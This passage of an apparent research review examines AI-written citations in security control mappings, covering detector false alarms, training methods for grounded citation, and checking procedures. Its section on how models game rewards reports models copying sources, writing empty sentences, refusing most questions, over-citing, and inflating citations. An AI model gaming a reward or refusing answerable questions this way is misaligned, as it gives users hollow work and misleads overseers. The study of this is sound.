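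False-alarm rates can also change sharply from one dataset to another. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested whether programs could recognise academic references with invented or incorrect details. One set contained artificial errors, and the other contained errors from real manuscripts. These are the percentages of genuine references that the programs wrongly flagged:

| Program | Artificial set | Real-world set |
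|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 26 |
| GPTZero | 17 | 47 |
| CiteAudit's own system | 4 | 5 |

GPTZero, from the company that examined EY's report (see section 5), caught 72 percent of the false references in both sets, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that their artificial errors are realistic. But its false-alarm rate nearly tripled between the two sets, and GPT-5.2 went from flagging no genuine references to flagging almost half. Results on artificial errors are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a program will raise in practice. Shi and colleagues also found that the commercial models did not reliably search when told to, which may explain some of these changes. The test covers only whether a reference exists and has the right details, so it does not measure overreach.

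The clearest warning is a correction İlter made to a published result. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led nowhere, and called this evidence of widespread hallucination. A reader's question prompted a second look, and İlter withdrew the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026).

The software had caused most of the apparent errors. It read references from PDF files, where the space after an identifier sometimes disappeared, so it treated the identifier and the following text as one address. Of the 154 broken links that the first study had called hallucinated, 116 had extra text attached in this way and another 33 had been cut short. None of the 939 citations that the first study had flagged was a fabricated reference. More than 200 of them did not match any reference in the papers and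 were probably scraps of tables, captions and broken lines.

İlter then read the reference lists from the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent. Nine of them combined pieces of real publications with invented details. Two of those nine had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a link check would have passed them. The new software's first pass flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, including only five of the 13. Reading the entries by hand exposed the other eight. No second person checked these verdicts, which İlter prepared with help from Claude.

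When errors are this rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. CiteAudit's own system caught 95 percent of the false references in the real-world set and wrongly flagged 5.2 percent of the genuine ones. At the rate İlter found, 10,000 references would contain about 14 fabrications. The system would catch 13 of them and wrongly flag about 515 genuine references. İlter also found 45 real works cited with wrong details, which CiteAudit would also count as errors. With those included, only about one flag in nine would be right.

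This calculation does not apply directly to citation overreach, which is far more common than fabrication in the web answers and research reports researchers have tested. A checker for overreach would have more real errors to find, but its verdicts would be more debatable.

### A test set for control mappings

Neither the datasets above nor the mapping tests in section 4 contain control mappings with support labels. The closest are Ren's labels for how two entries relate and the auditors' verdicts on written policies in Negi and colleagues' test. Neither records whether a source supports the wording of a particular claim, or what the source leaves unproved.

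One row of a suitable set could look like this. It uses Lethaby's claim about account management from section 1:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | AC-02 satisfies ISO/IEC 27001, A.5.15 |
| Sources | The full text of both entries, with their editions |
| Verdict | Partial support |
| What the sources support | Managing accounts helps an organisation control access |
| What they do not prove | That AC-02 is enough by itself, or that any company has put it in place |
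| Individual ratings | Each expert's verdict and reason, recorded before any discussion |

The exact wording of the claim matters because "AC-02 supports A.5.15" would count as fully supported under NIST's definition of "supports". Keeping the individual ratings would show how far experts agree. Their reasons are likely to vary the most, so it would help to have them choose from a fixed list of reasons, such as a dropped condition, a stronger verb or missing evidence that a control works.

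The set would also need deliberately difficult rows. Voicu's pairs of similarly worded controls are a good example, but there were only eight. Estimating a checker's accuracy to within five percentage points requires almost 400 rows, and a separate estimate for each type of error requires that many rows of each type. The set should include enough correct mappings to reveal false alarms. Some rows should come from documents published after the models were trained, so that a model cannot rely on memory.

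Copyright limits what a public set can include. Anyone can republish SP 800-53, but including the full text of ISO's Annex A would require permission. The set's makers could get that permission, leave ISO out, or publish only the labels and clause numbers for users who have their own copies. If they used free paraphrases instead, a checker sometimes could not see the overreach (see section 1).

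## Can models be trained to cite only what a source supports?

Training can make a model much better at identifying the passage behind a sentence. It has done less to stop the sentence from claiming more than the passage supports, and models trained to raise a support score often do so through shortcuts, such as copying the source or saying very little. The experiments below cover general questions, science, medicine and law. None trained or tested a model on control mappings.

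### Training on cited answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the behaviour its developers want. Few people write long answers with a citation after every sentence, so Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, had a language model produce the examples in four steps:

1. The model reads a long document and writes a question and an answer.
2. A search uses each sentence of the answer to find related chunks of the document, and the model cites the chunks that fit.
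3. The model narrows each citation to the particular sentences that support the statement.
4. Software discards any example in which fewer than 20 percent of the statements have a citation.

This gave 44,600 examples, which the team used to fine-tune two small open models. They also trained a copy of one model on the same questions and answers without the citations. On 50 questions from real users, the model trained with citations had a citation F1 (a score that combines citation precision and recall) of 63.6 percent, and the copy trained without them had 6.3 percent. Much of the difference is due to format, because the copy gave either malformed citations or none. GPT-4o, a fairer comparison, scored 65.6 percent on the whole benchmark, while the two models trained with citations scored 72.0 and 69.2 percent. Training with citations also made the answers slightly more accurate than training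 without them.

Neither the examples nor the scoring was strict about claims that go beyond their sources. The last step counts citations without checking them. The scoring gives half marks for recall and full marks for precision when a passage supports only part of a statement. The claim that ISO/IEC 27001 requires all security objectives to be measurable, with a citation to clause 6.2, would therefore get an F1 of 67 percent, but zero under the stricter definitions in section 2.

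### Removing the cited passage

A model can also score its own citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reasoned that if a passage is the basis for a statement, deleting the passage should make the model less likely to write the statement, and showing the model only that passage should keep the statement likely. Let *r* be the statement, *C* the whole document and *E* the cited sentences:

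- Drop = log p(*r* | *C*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)
- Hold = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C*)
- Reward = drop + hold = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

Suppose a model has written the claim about measurable objectives and cited clause 6.2. These probabilities are invented:

| What the model can see | Probability of the statement |
|---|---|
| The whole standard | 0.20 |
| The standard without clause 6.2 | 0.02 |
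| Clause 6.2 alone | 0.16 |

With natural logarithms, the drop is 2.30, the hold is −0.22 and the reward is 2.08. A citation to an unrelated clause would score far lower because deleting that clause would barely change the first probability.

Chuang and colleagues applied this to a model already trained on the LongCite examples. For each statement, the model proposed ten citations and software kept the one with the highest reward, which raised the average F1 from 73.8 to 77.5 percent. They then trained the model to prefer the winning citations to its original ones, using only 2,000 documents and no human labels. The trained model scored 77.9 percent, or 79.1 percent when software again chose among ten citations.

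The method improves the choice of passage but does not change the statement, because the two answers in every training pair differ only in their citations. My invented example earns a high reward even though the claim drops "if practicable", because the claim does come from clause 6.2. The reward can also undervalue a good citation. If the model remembers the standard so well that the statement's probability stays at 0.18 without the clause, the reward falls to about −0.12.

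### Reinforcement learning with citation rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the studies below use GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, software scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

What the model learns depends on what the score covers:

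| System | What earns the reward | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thai legal models | Citing the expected sections of law, all from the supplied text | The answer can misstate a section |
| ATTRICITE | Finding the paper that the original author cited | The paper may not support the sentence |
| C-GRPO search agents | Finding the facts a question depends on, with support somewhere in the cited pages | A citation can sit beside the wrong sentence |

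The closest work to citing framework entries is *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025), which gives a model up to 1 point for the right format, 0.5 for citing only sections that appear in the prompt, and 1 for matching the answer key. A similar reward for SP 800-53 would discourage invented and misnumbered controls, but a model could still earn full marks while claiming that AC-02 "satisfies" an ISO control it only partly covers. *ATTRICITE* (2026) has the same limitation because its reward is 1 for citing the recorded paper and 0 for citing any other.

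*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tries to reward a search agent's reasoning as well as its answer. The method breaks a hard search question into single facts, and a judge checks whether the agent named each missing person or thing, whether the cited pages support each fact, and whether the supported facts connect to the final answer. Only correct answers earn this extra reward. On one benchmark of difficult web searches, a model with 30 billion parameters answered 24.8 percent of questions correctly after this training, compared with 18.9 percent after training that rewarded only correct answers. Because the benchmark score counts correct answers, it shows that the model searches better but not that it cites better. The judge also checks facts against all the cited pages together and ignores any claim that isn't one of the listed facts.

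*MCite-RL* (2026) directly measures the citations of a model that answers questions from images of documents and cites regions of those images. Removing all the citation rewards from training lowered both citation precision, from 36 to 21 percent, and answer accuracy, from 60 to 54 percent.

The evidence from longer reports is harder to interpret. Shao, Asai and colleagues (*DR Tulu*, 2025) trained the research agent that held up best under revision in section 2. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a test of literature reports, which includes citation precision and recall, from 72.3 to 88.3. But they used a citation reward only for the first 650 training steps, and when they split a run into versions with and without it, the two performed about equally well. They attribute the gains mainly to their other reward, which is based on a list of content criteria that a language model keeps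 updating during training.

### How models game the reward

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how models game a reward for supported answers. The basic reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the supplied passages. The easiest way for a model to increase it is to copy sentences from those passages. People who labelled one dataset found that 12.2 percent of the sentences models wrote themselves lacked support, compared with 1.9 percent of those they copied.

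They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on this reward. They also tried two common defences: a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and a penalty for copying. These are results on one set of questions:

| Training | Sentences supported, the reward (%) | Words copied (%) | Words per answer | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Match with expected answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
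| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

An "empty" sentence adds no information beyond what is in the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Training with the support reward alone produced a nearly perfect score but much worse answers. Each penalty prevented one shortcut but encouraged another. With the copying penalty, the model refused almost two-thirds of the questions.

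Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it instead of copying it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. They also score each sentence separately, whereas ordinary GRPO reinforces a copied sentence in a good answer as much as the rest of that answer.

Across four small models and five sets of questions, this training cut the rate of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves by a median of 38 percent. The models also wrote 46 percent more supported sentences of their own. The improvement held on the three sets not used in training, which is the best evidence here that such training carries over to new topics. Human annotators confirmed it for one model on one of those three sets, where unsupported sentences fell from 33.2 to 24.8 percent. However, the trained models refused less often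 when the passages did not contain the answer, and in those cases the judge preferred the original model's refusal.

Copying is less of a problem in compliance work than in general answers. An exact copy of clause 6.2 keeps the words "if practicable". Pham and colleagues also accept that their method is unnecessary where users want quotations. But a model writing a mapping has to describe how two entries relate, and neither entry contains a sentence it can copy to do this.

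A model can also cite too much. Chuang and colleagues found that the highest-scoring citations tended to be slightly long, and a model trained on them learned to cite more text instead of better text. On one set of questions, its F1 fell to 60.5 percent, from 64.1 percent before training. They fixed this by padding the lower-scoring citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished them from the higher-scoring ones, and F1 rose to 71.5 percent. *MCite-RL* similarly found that rewarding only the intermediate steps led to overly large image regions. To limit excessive citation, Zhang, Lv and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages per answer.

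A model might also take a shortcut by citing whichever source most easily supports its claim. Micah's summary of clause 6.2 omits the qualifier (see section 1), so a reward that checks only support would favour citing the summary over the standard for the claim about measurable objectives. To prevent this, developers would have to score the choice of source as well, for example by giving no credit for a secondary page when the standard is available.

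Finally, a model can learn the checker's mistakes. If a checker overlooks the difference between "should" and "shall", training will never discourage that swap and may encourage it. Loose instructions to the checker have the same effect. The judge prompt for citation precision in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts a passage that supports "some key points" of a statement, so dropping a condition does not lower that score. Using a separate checker helps. *VeriCite* (2025) reports worse answers and citations when one general model did both the writing and the checking. Researchers should also evaluate the trained model with a checker not used in training, as Pham and colleagues did, and with people.

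Ordinary training may already reward the appearance of support (see section 6). *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Asking for citations sharply increased invented references in the trained assistants but not in the base models, a difference of 48 percentage points. A scoring model that saw only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed, rated the assistants' answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they had more citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. The assistants may just have been better at following instructions to cite, and the study did not change the reward during training.

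### Better citations, less complete answers

A citation score can rise while a report becomes less useful. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), training for citation quality alone improved the citations in long answers, but the answers contained less of the expected information. Training for correct answers alone made the answers longer and their citations worse.

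The order of work matters too. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of getting GLM-4, the model that wrote their examples, to produce cited answers without further training:

| Method | Citation F1 (%) | Answer quality compared with an uncited answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole document and write a cited answer | 65.4 | 95 |
| Select sentences by search, then write a cited answer from them | 79.1 | 79 |
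| Write the answer, then find citations for it | 65.8 | 100 |

Selecting the evidence first gave the best citations but the worst answers. On summaries of government reports, this method reached a citation F1 of 91 percent but scored 29 for correct and complete content, compared with 66 for a summary without citations. A policy brief written this way could have excellent references but omit most of the important points.

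### Choosing and quoting the passage

In passage-first writing, the model picks one passage, writes one sentence from it, and then picks the next. A model with clause 6.2 in view is probably less likely to omit the qualifier than one that writes from memory and looks for a citation later. It can still omit the qualifier, and it may struggle with conclusions that depend on several passages. The search-first test above is only rough evidence for this approach because it selected all the sentences at once.

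A related method makes the model quote its evidence. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, require a document identifier and an exact quotation after every claim. They compared three ways of getting this from two small open models, none of which involved training:

- *Prompting* simply asks for the format.
- *Constrained writing* blocks any next word that would break the format or depart from the document's text while the model is quoting.
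- *Later correction* lets the model write freely, then replaces each nearly correct quotation with the closest passage in the document.

The table shows how well Qwen3-8B's citations matched the expected documents and passages, as F1 scores in percent:

| Method | General questions: document | Passage | Biomedical questions: document | Passage | Expert questions: document | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
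| Prompting | 34 | 13 | 58 | 6 | 56 | 6 |
| Constrained writing | 75 | 55 | 43 | 17 | 66 | 27 |
| Later correction | 81 | 62 | 49 | 24 | 54 | 28 |

Both stricter methods found the right passage much more often than prompting did, but on the specialist questions they still usually missed it. When a model failed to produce a valid quotation after several attempts, the software returned a statement that it could not answer. This happened with about 40 percent of the general questions. The models also tended to cite the documents that came first, with 82 percent of citations on the biomedical questions going to the first two of five documents. If a crosswalk tool lists candidate controls in numerical order, a similar tendency could favour the low-numbered ones.

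Yeginbergen and colleagues also tested ReClaim, an earlier method that alternates between claims and evidence. With Qwen3-8B, ReClaim was better than constrained writing at finding passages on all three sets of questions, but with a second model it was better on only one. They describe ReClaim as writing each claim before its evidence, so the result doesn't show whether choosing the passage first would help.

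Some providers now build citation into their products. In January 2025, Anthropic introduced a citations feature for Claude that links statements to passages in documents the user supplies. Chuang and colleagues measured its citation F1 at 81.3 percent, a little above the score of their own much smaller model. The feature had trouble splitting Chinese text into sentences and cited very long passages until they split the text themselves.

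Using software to copy quotations directly from a document prevents fabricated or misworded quotations and makes checking much faster, but it doesn't make the claim true. *Verifiable by Construction* tested models that quoted sources for clinical claims. The quotations fully supported 34 to 79 percent of the claims, depending on the model, and nearly all the other claims were partly supported. The automatic judge was somewhat stricter than the two human raters (see section 7), so the true rates of full support may be a little higher.

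### Teaching a model to say what a source does not show

A more ambitious goal is to train a model to write sentences like "Clause 6.2 requires measurable objectives where practicable, but the clause does not show that the company has any." The model must notice that the source does not fully support the claim, describe the gap correctly, and either narrow the claim or state what the source does not show.

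Research on abstention covers a simpler version of this problem, in which a model learns to say that it doesn't know. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) points on average, so the model should answer only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the threshold is 50 percent, and with λ = 4 it is 80 percent. In experiments on logic puzzles, higher penalties produced more cautious models.

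Rewarding abstention is risky. *TruthRL* (2025) compared three rewards for it and found that zero worked best. At −0.5, the model made up more answers, and at +0.5, it abstained too often. But abstaining is all or nothing, so a model that refuses to map AC-02 to ISO's access control entry gives the reader less information than one that explains which part of that entry AC-02 covers.

Other researchers have trained checkers to recognise insufficient evidence. *Veri-R1* (2025) rewards a model for choosing correctly among "support", "refute" and "not enough info", and separately for finding the right evidence, so a lucky guess gets a smaller reward. *SEVA* (2026) comes closest to the goal because its checker also identifies which part of a claim the source doesn't support. In one example, the claim is that 60 percent of participants "significantly improved", but the source says only that they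 "showed improvement". The checker matches the percentage, reports that "significantly" is missing from the source, labels the problem "scope inflation" and proposes deleting the word.

Reinforcement learning improved this checker's verdicts on two public benchmarks by 9 and 11 points, but made them 3 points worse on a third, where it rejected too many claims. It also raised the share of outputs that followed the required format from 72 to 100 percent. These figures measure the verdicts and the form of the explanations, but not how often the explanations name the right gap, which people find hardest to agree on (see section 7).

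A checker like this could guide a writer. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) showed a model its errors and omissions so it could correct them, and the share of accurate statements rose from 64 to 88 percent without any training. But none of these projects trained a model to write claims together with their limits.

Such training would create a new shortcut. The sentence "this does not show that the control is effective" is true of every row in every crosswalk. Soldani sensibly gives such a warning once for the whole crosswalk. A model rewarded for stating true limits could attach it to all 300 rows and never mention that one row leaves out a condition stated in its source. The training would have to reward only limits that matter to the particular claim.

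### An experiment on control mappings

The published crosswalk from ATT&CK to SP 800-53, which Radaideh and Khreis used as an answer key, could supply thousands of training pairs. But training on it alone would only teach a model to choose the expected control, as ATTRICITE learns to choose the expected paper. Testing for overreach requires labelled rows like those described in section 7.

With those, researchers could compare four versions of the same open-weight model, all with the full text of both entries:

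| Version | Training |
|---|---|
| A | None, with instructions to match the source and state its limits |
| B | Fine-tuning on rows written by experts |
| C | Reinforcement learning that rewards supported claims |
| D | Reinforcement learning that rewards supported claims and relevant limits |

Version A matters because instructions and full documents already reduced overstatement considerably in Singha Roy and colleagues' experiment (see section 6). If D does no better than A, the training isn't worth doing. Comparing C with D would show whether rewarding limits adds anything to an ordinary support reward.

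The test should include frameworks that the models did not train on, such as the EU AI Act. Some test rows should come in pairs that differ only in the source. For example, clause 6.2 would include "if practicable" in one version, and an editor would remove it from the other. A model that reads the source will state the condition only when it is there, while a model that relies on memory or adds stock warnings will write the same thing both times.

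Experts who don't know which version produced each row would then judge whether the claim overstates the source, whether the stated limit is correct and specific, how many of the expected mappings the model found, and how often it declined to answer. Existing judging instructions could help them apply the labels consistently. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) counts a claim as supported only "at the strength and scope the authors state" and has a separate label for overstatement, while *RIGOURATE* (2026) rates overstatement from 0 to 1.

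If version A overstated 30 percent of its claims and version D 20 percent, the researchers would need about 300 rows per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Training would be a success if D overstated fewer claims than A on the unfamiliar frameworks and found as many correct mappings. If the improvement appeared only on the frameworks used in training, an organisation would have to retrain the model, or at least test it again, whenever it adopted a new standard.

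## How can a mapping or a policy brief be checked before it is used?

Software can easily look up every identifier, title, link and quotation in a document. People still have to read the most important claims, because these lookups don't show whether a claim goes further than its source. Much of the evidence below comes from academic papers and web answers, though two of the systems work on security material.

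### Six checks, cheapest first

| Check | Who can do it | What it catches | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identifier exists in the named version | A program | Fabricated entries, such as PM-40 | It may be the wrong entry |
| The identifier matches the title | A program, with a person for near matches | Misnumbering, such as T1556.004 with the title of T1548.002 | The entry may not contain the claim |
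| The link opens | A program | Dead and invented addresses | The page may lack the cited fact |
| The quotation is in the source | A program | Invented and altered quotations | The quotation may stop before a condition |
| The relation between two entries is justified | A person with both texts | "Equal" for entries that only overlap | The surrounding sentence may claim more than the relation |
| The claim goes no further than the passage | A person, perhaps with an LLM judge | Misattribution and overreach | The company may not have the control |

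The first check needs a version as well as a number, because a reference to a renumbered law or standard can pass a lookup in the wrong version (see section 3).

Checking that a link opens catches few bad citations. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested ways of spotting false academic references. A program that only checked whether each reference's permanent identifier led anywhere caught 22 percent of the false ones. A real source can also contradict the claim it is cited for. When a model in *MagTrace* (2026) answered questions about magnetic materials from memory, 21 of the 122 cited papers with readable abstracts contradicted its claims. A link check would also have passed every unfaithful citation that Seo and colleagues found.

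A quotation check has a similar weakness. A program would accept "be measurable" as a quotation from clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 27001, even though it omits the clause's qualifier. Showing the reviewer the whole sentence around each quotation makes such an omission easier to see.

The order of the checks affects the results as well as the cost. These are some of Kim and colleagues' figures:

| Method | False references caught (%) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (%) |
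|---|---|---|
| Database lookup program | 82 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 92 | 16 |
| Sonnet 4.6, free to call the program | 99 | 43 |
| Program first, then Sonnet 4.6 for unsettled entries | 99 | 4 |

Models with search tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing. Having the program settle the easy cases first avoided most of these false alarms. The result in the last row is probably a best case, because Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test. They also ran the third row in May 2026 and the other two Sonnet rows in September, and the service may have changed in between.

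Framework entries should be easier to look up than papers, because a catalogue such as SP 800-53 has a complete official list. Academic papers often have 30 to more than 100 references, and *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that automatic lookup leaves about 5 to 10 of them per paper for a person to check.

### A model proposes and fixed rules decide

Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *AspisAI*, apply this idea to control mappings. Their system holds 26 requirements from ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's CSF 2.0, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and Cyber Essentials, a UK scheme of basic safeguards. In an optional part of the system, a language model proposes a relationship between two requirements. A program accepts the proposal only if it meets three conditions:

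- Both identifiers exist in the system.
- The type of relationship is on a permitted list.
- The mapping is consistent with NIST's own published references between frameworks.

The program flags everything else as a probable hallucination. Its rules involve no chance or model judgement, so the same proposal always gets the same result.

The first two conditions are sound, but the third treats NIST's references as the standard for correctness. It flags a correct mapping that NIST has not listed the same way it flags an invented one, so the system can only confirm mappings that are already known.

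The team compared seven of its own handmade mappings between the CSF and ISO/IEC 27001 with NIST's references. Four matched exactly, and the other three pointed to a different control in the same ISO family. If the third condition requires an exact match, the program would reject those three mappings, which its own designers consider correct. It could accept cryptography (A.8.24) in place of secure development (A.8.25) if any control in the same family is enough. Seven mappings are also too few to estimate the rate of exact agreement reliably, since it could be anywhere from 18 to 90 percent.

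Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues publish no results for mappings that a model proposed, so it is unknown how many would pass the three conditions, or how many of those would be right.

Another part of the system compares a company's evidence with fixed conditions. For example, a rule linked to Article 32 of GDPR requires encryption to cover at least 95 percent of data. When a simulated energy company reported 85 percent, the system returned "partial" and identified encryption coverage as the gap, which is more useful to an engineer than a score. But the team found that the system accepts declarations without proof, so a company could simply enter "encryption: true". The team therefore limits its claims to declared compliance.

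### Valid codes for the wrong technique

In *CortexCTI*, Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a database for threat analysts from 321 vendor reports and four public catalogues, including ATT&CK. GPT-5.4 mini read the reports and suggested which attack technique each passage described. Software then looked up every identifier in a fixed copy of the catalogue and compared every stored passage with the original report, character by character. It would have rejected the whole database if a single check had failed. The finished database had no fabricated identifiers or altered passages, and cost $1.86 in model fees to build.

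The model still often chose the wrong technique. On test passages with known answers, 61 percent of the techniques it named were correct, and it found 69 percent of the expected ones. Cheng and colleagues sorted its 63 wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| A neighbouring technique | 35 |
| No technique to name | 24 |
| A technique confused with its own sub-technique, or the reverse | 19 |
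| Something a defender does, not an attacker | 11 |
| Other | 11 |

All these errors can pass the lookup, but an analyst can at least read the stored passage to see what the model based its choice on.

AI agents gave better answers when they had access to the database. Averaged over nine tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 when it searched plain files and 0.83 with the database and its instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.48 to 0.74. Cheng and colleagues did not test the identifier check separately, so these gains can be attributed only to the system as a whole.

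The largest gains came on questions whose answers depend on links between catalogues. On a sample of these questions, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.51 to 0.54 with search tools alone, and to 0.74 when it could also follow the official links. The benefit was smaller and less consistent when a model had to recognise a technique in a report's prose. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.55 to 0.66, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 0.60 to 0.54.

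### How many citations to read

Reading the sources behind a 300-row crosswalk would take 25 hours at five minutes per row. Checking a random sample takes less time, but a small sample can easily miss a real problem. If a share *p* of the citations is wrong and someone checks *n* of them, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

About 5.3 percent of ENISA's footnotes were wrong (see section 5). The chance that 20 random ones would include no errors is 0.947²⁰, or about a third. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, a checker would need to read about 55. The number depends heavily on how common the errors are:

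| Share of citations with an error (%) | Chance that 20 checks find none (%) | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 299 |
| 5.3 (ENISA's footnotes) | 34 | About 55 |
| 7.1 (overreach in Seo and colleagues' web answers) | 23 | 41 |
| 30 | Less than 1 | 9 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample of *n* citations contains no errors. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest error rate still reasonably consistent with that result. If a reviewer checks 20 citations and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 15 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 citations with no errors.

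These figures assume that the checker notices every error. If the checker notices only 60 percent of them, the ENISA example needs about 93 footnotes instead of 55. The sample must also be random, since the first 20 footnotes may all come from one careful author.

Checking a sample gives no assurance about any particular claim outside it. If a purchase, an audit result or a legal duty depends on one row, someone should read that row's sources whatever the sample shows. If the sample contains an invented source, it is sensible to check the rest of the document.

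### Readers rarely check, and trust citations anyway

Authors can't rely on their readers to check citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate their trust in its answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

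People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10 percent. A "check" meant holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address, so even that figure overstates how often people verified a source. People who checked random citations this way trusted the answer no more than an uncited one. A quick look may have exposed the bad links, or the people who looked may have been more sceptical to begin with.

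Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, they report that broken or invented references increased trust in AI search answers as much as real ones did. People who trusted the answers more also spent less time evaluating them. However, participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw none, so references do encourage some people to look.

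Studies differ on how much people care whether an answer's citations support it. In *Search Arena* (2025), irrelevant citations made an answer almost as attractive as supporting ones did, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Users of *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that matched the text, perhaps because they knew the subject better or cared more about sources. None of these experiments tested auditors or compliance staff, whose work requires skepticism.

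### How long checking takes

Careful checking is hard even for experts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields and hid 143 claims with known answers among the others. The specialists judged only 60.8 percent of these correctly. Of the 143 claims, 120 contained planted errors, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes involved a planted error.

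The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9 percent after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and reasons from increasingly capable AI checkers, though seeing the same claims repeatedly may also have helped. In the first round, seeing the AI's verdicts and reasons led them to correct 32 mistakes but also to change 4 right answers to wrong ones. On the 16 claims that both the specialists and the AI had got wrong, no specialist found the right answer. A model's verdict is therefore a useful second opinion, but its agreement with a specialist doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right.

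The project's specialists spent more than 400 hours checking 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. They compared the claims with the wider literature, which takes longer than comparing a claim with one cited passage.

Software can reduce the time checking takes. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students reviewed scientific papers with and without a report from an AI tool. With the report, they took 24.8 minutes per paper and identified 9.4 issues, compared with 95.6 minutes and 5.6 issues without it. These times exclude the tool's own work, and the reviews covered more than citations.

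*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that checks every cited claim in a manuscript, typically in 11 minutes. In one test, the tool could get the full text of only 58 percent of the references, and more than half of the missing ones had no free copy anywhere. On eight manuscripts, its verdicts matched a human annotator's 71 percent of the time. In most disagreements, the tool rated a claim "partially supported" and the person rated it "supported", which takes up a reviewer's time but is safer than the reverse.

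Writers can also make their documents faster to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, 2024) timed people as they compared sentences with their sources. Paraphrases took over 40 percent longer to check than direct quotations, and some freely written text took three times as long. A mapping that quotes the relevant words of both entries in each row would save reviewers much of the searching.

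### One row through every check

AspisAI's worked example shows how the checks fit together. A simulated energy company reports that it has an approved access policy and has switched on multi-factor authentication, with 95 percent coverage. One rule, which requires at least 90 percent coverage, links these facts to ISO/IEC 27001 control A.8.5, CSF outcome PR.AA-01 and a Cyber Essentials requirement. The system returns "compliant" for all three. Suppose a compliance report turns the first two results into this sentence: "The company's multi-factor authentication satisfies ISO/IEC 27001 A.8.5 and CSF PR.AA-01."

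| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Both exist in the current editions, ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and CSF 2.0, but not in the previous ones. The sentence should name the editions. |
| Titles | A.8.5 is Secure Authentication. CSF outcomes have no short titles, so the checker has to compare the full wording. PR.AA-01 is about managing identities and credentials. |
| Links | The CSF is free online. The checker needs a licensed copy of the ISO standard. |
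| Quotations | The sentence has none, so the checker adds the relevant words from each entry. |
| Relation | The entries are related but not equal. PR.AA-03, on authenticating users, services and hardware, is a closer match for A.8.5. |
| Claim and passage | "Satisfies" goes too far for both entries. |

The lookups show nothing false in the sentence, but it fails the last check. Multi-factor authentication is one way to provide secure authentication, but under A.8.5 the method should also fit the organisation's access restrictions and access control policy. The 90 percent threshold comes from AspisAI's rule, not from the ISO control. For PR.AA-01, the company has given no evidence about how it issues or withdraws credentials.

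The checker can now write the support label. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, has a good model for this in its instructions to an LLM judge. The judge must record what the source supports and its limits in separate fields, and must not use other sources to rescue a weak citation. A failure to obtain the source does not count as a contradiction. Applied to this row, the label could read:

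| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Partial support |
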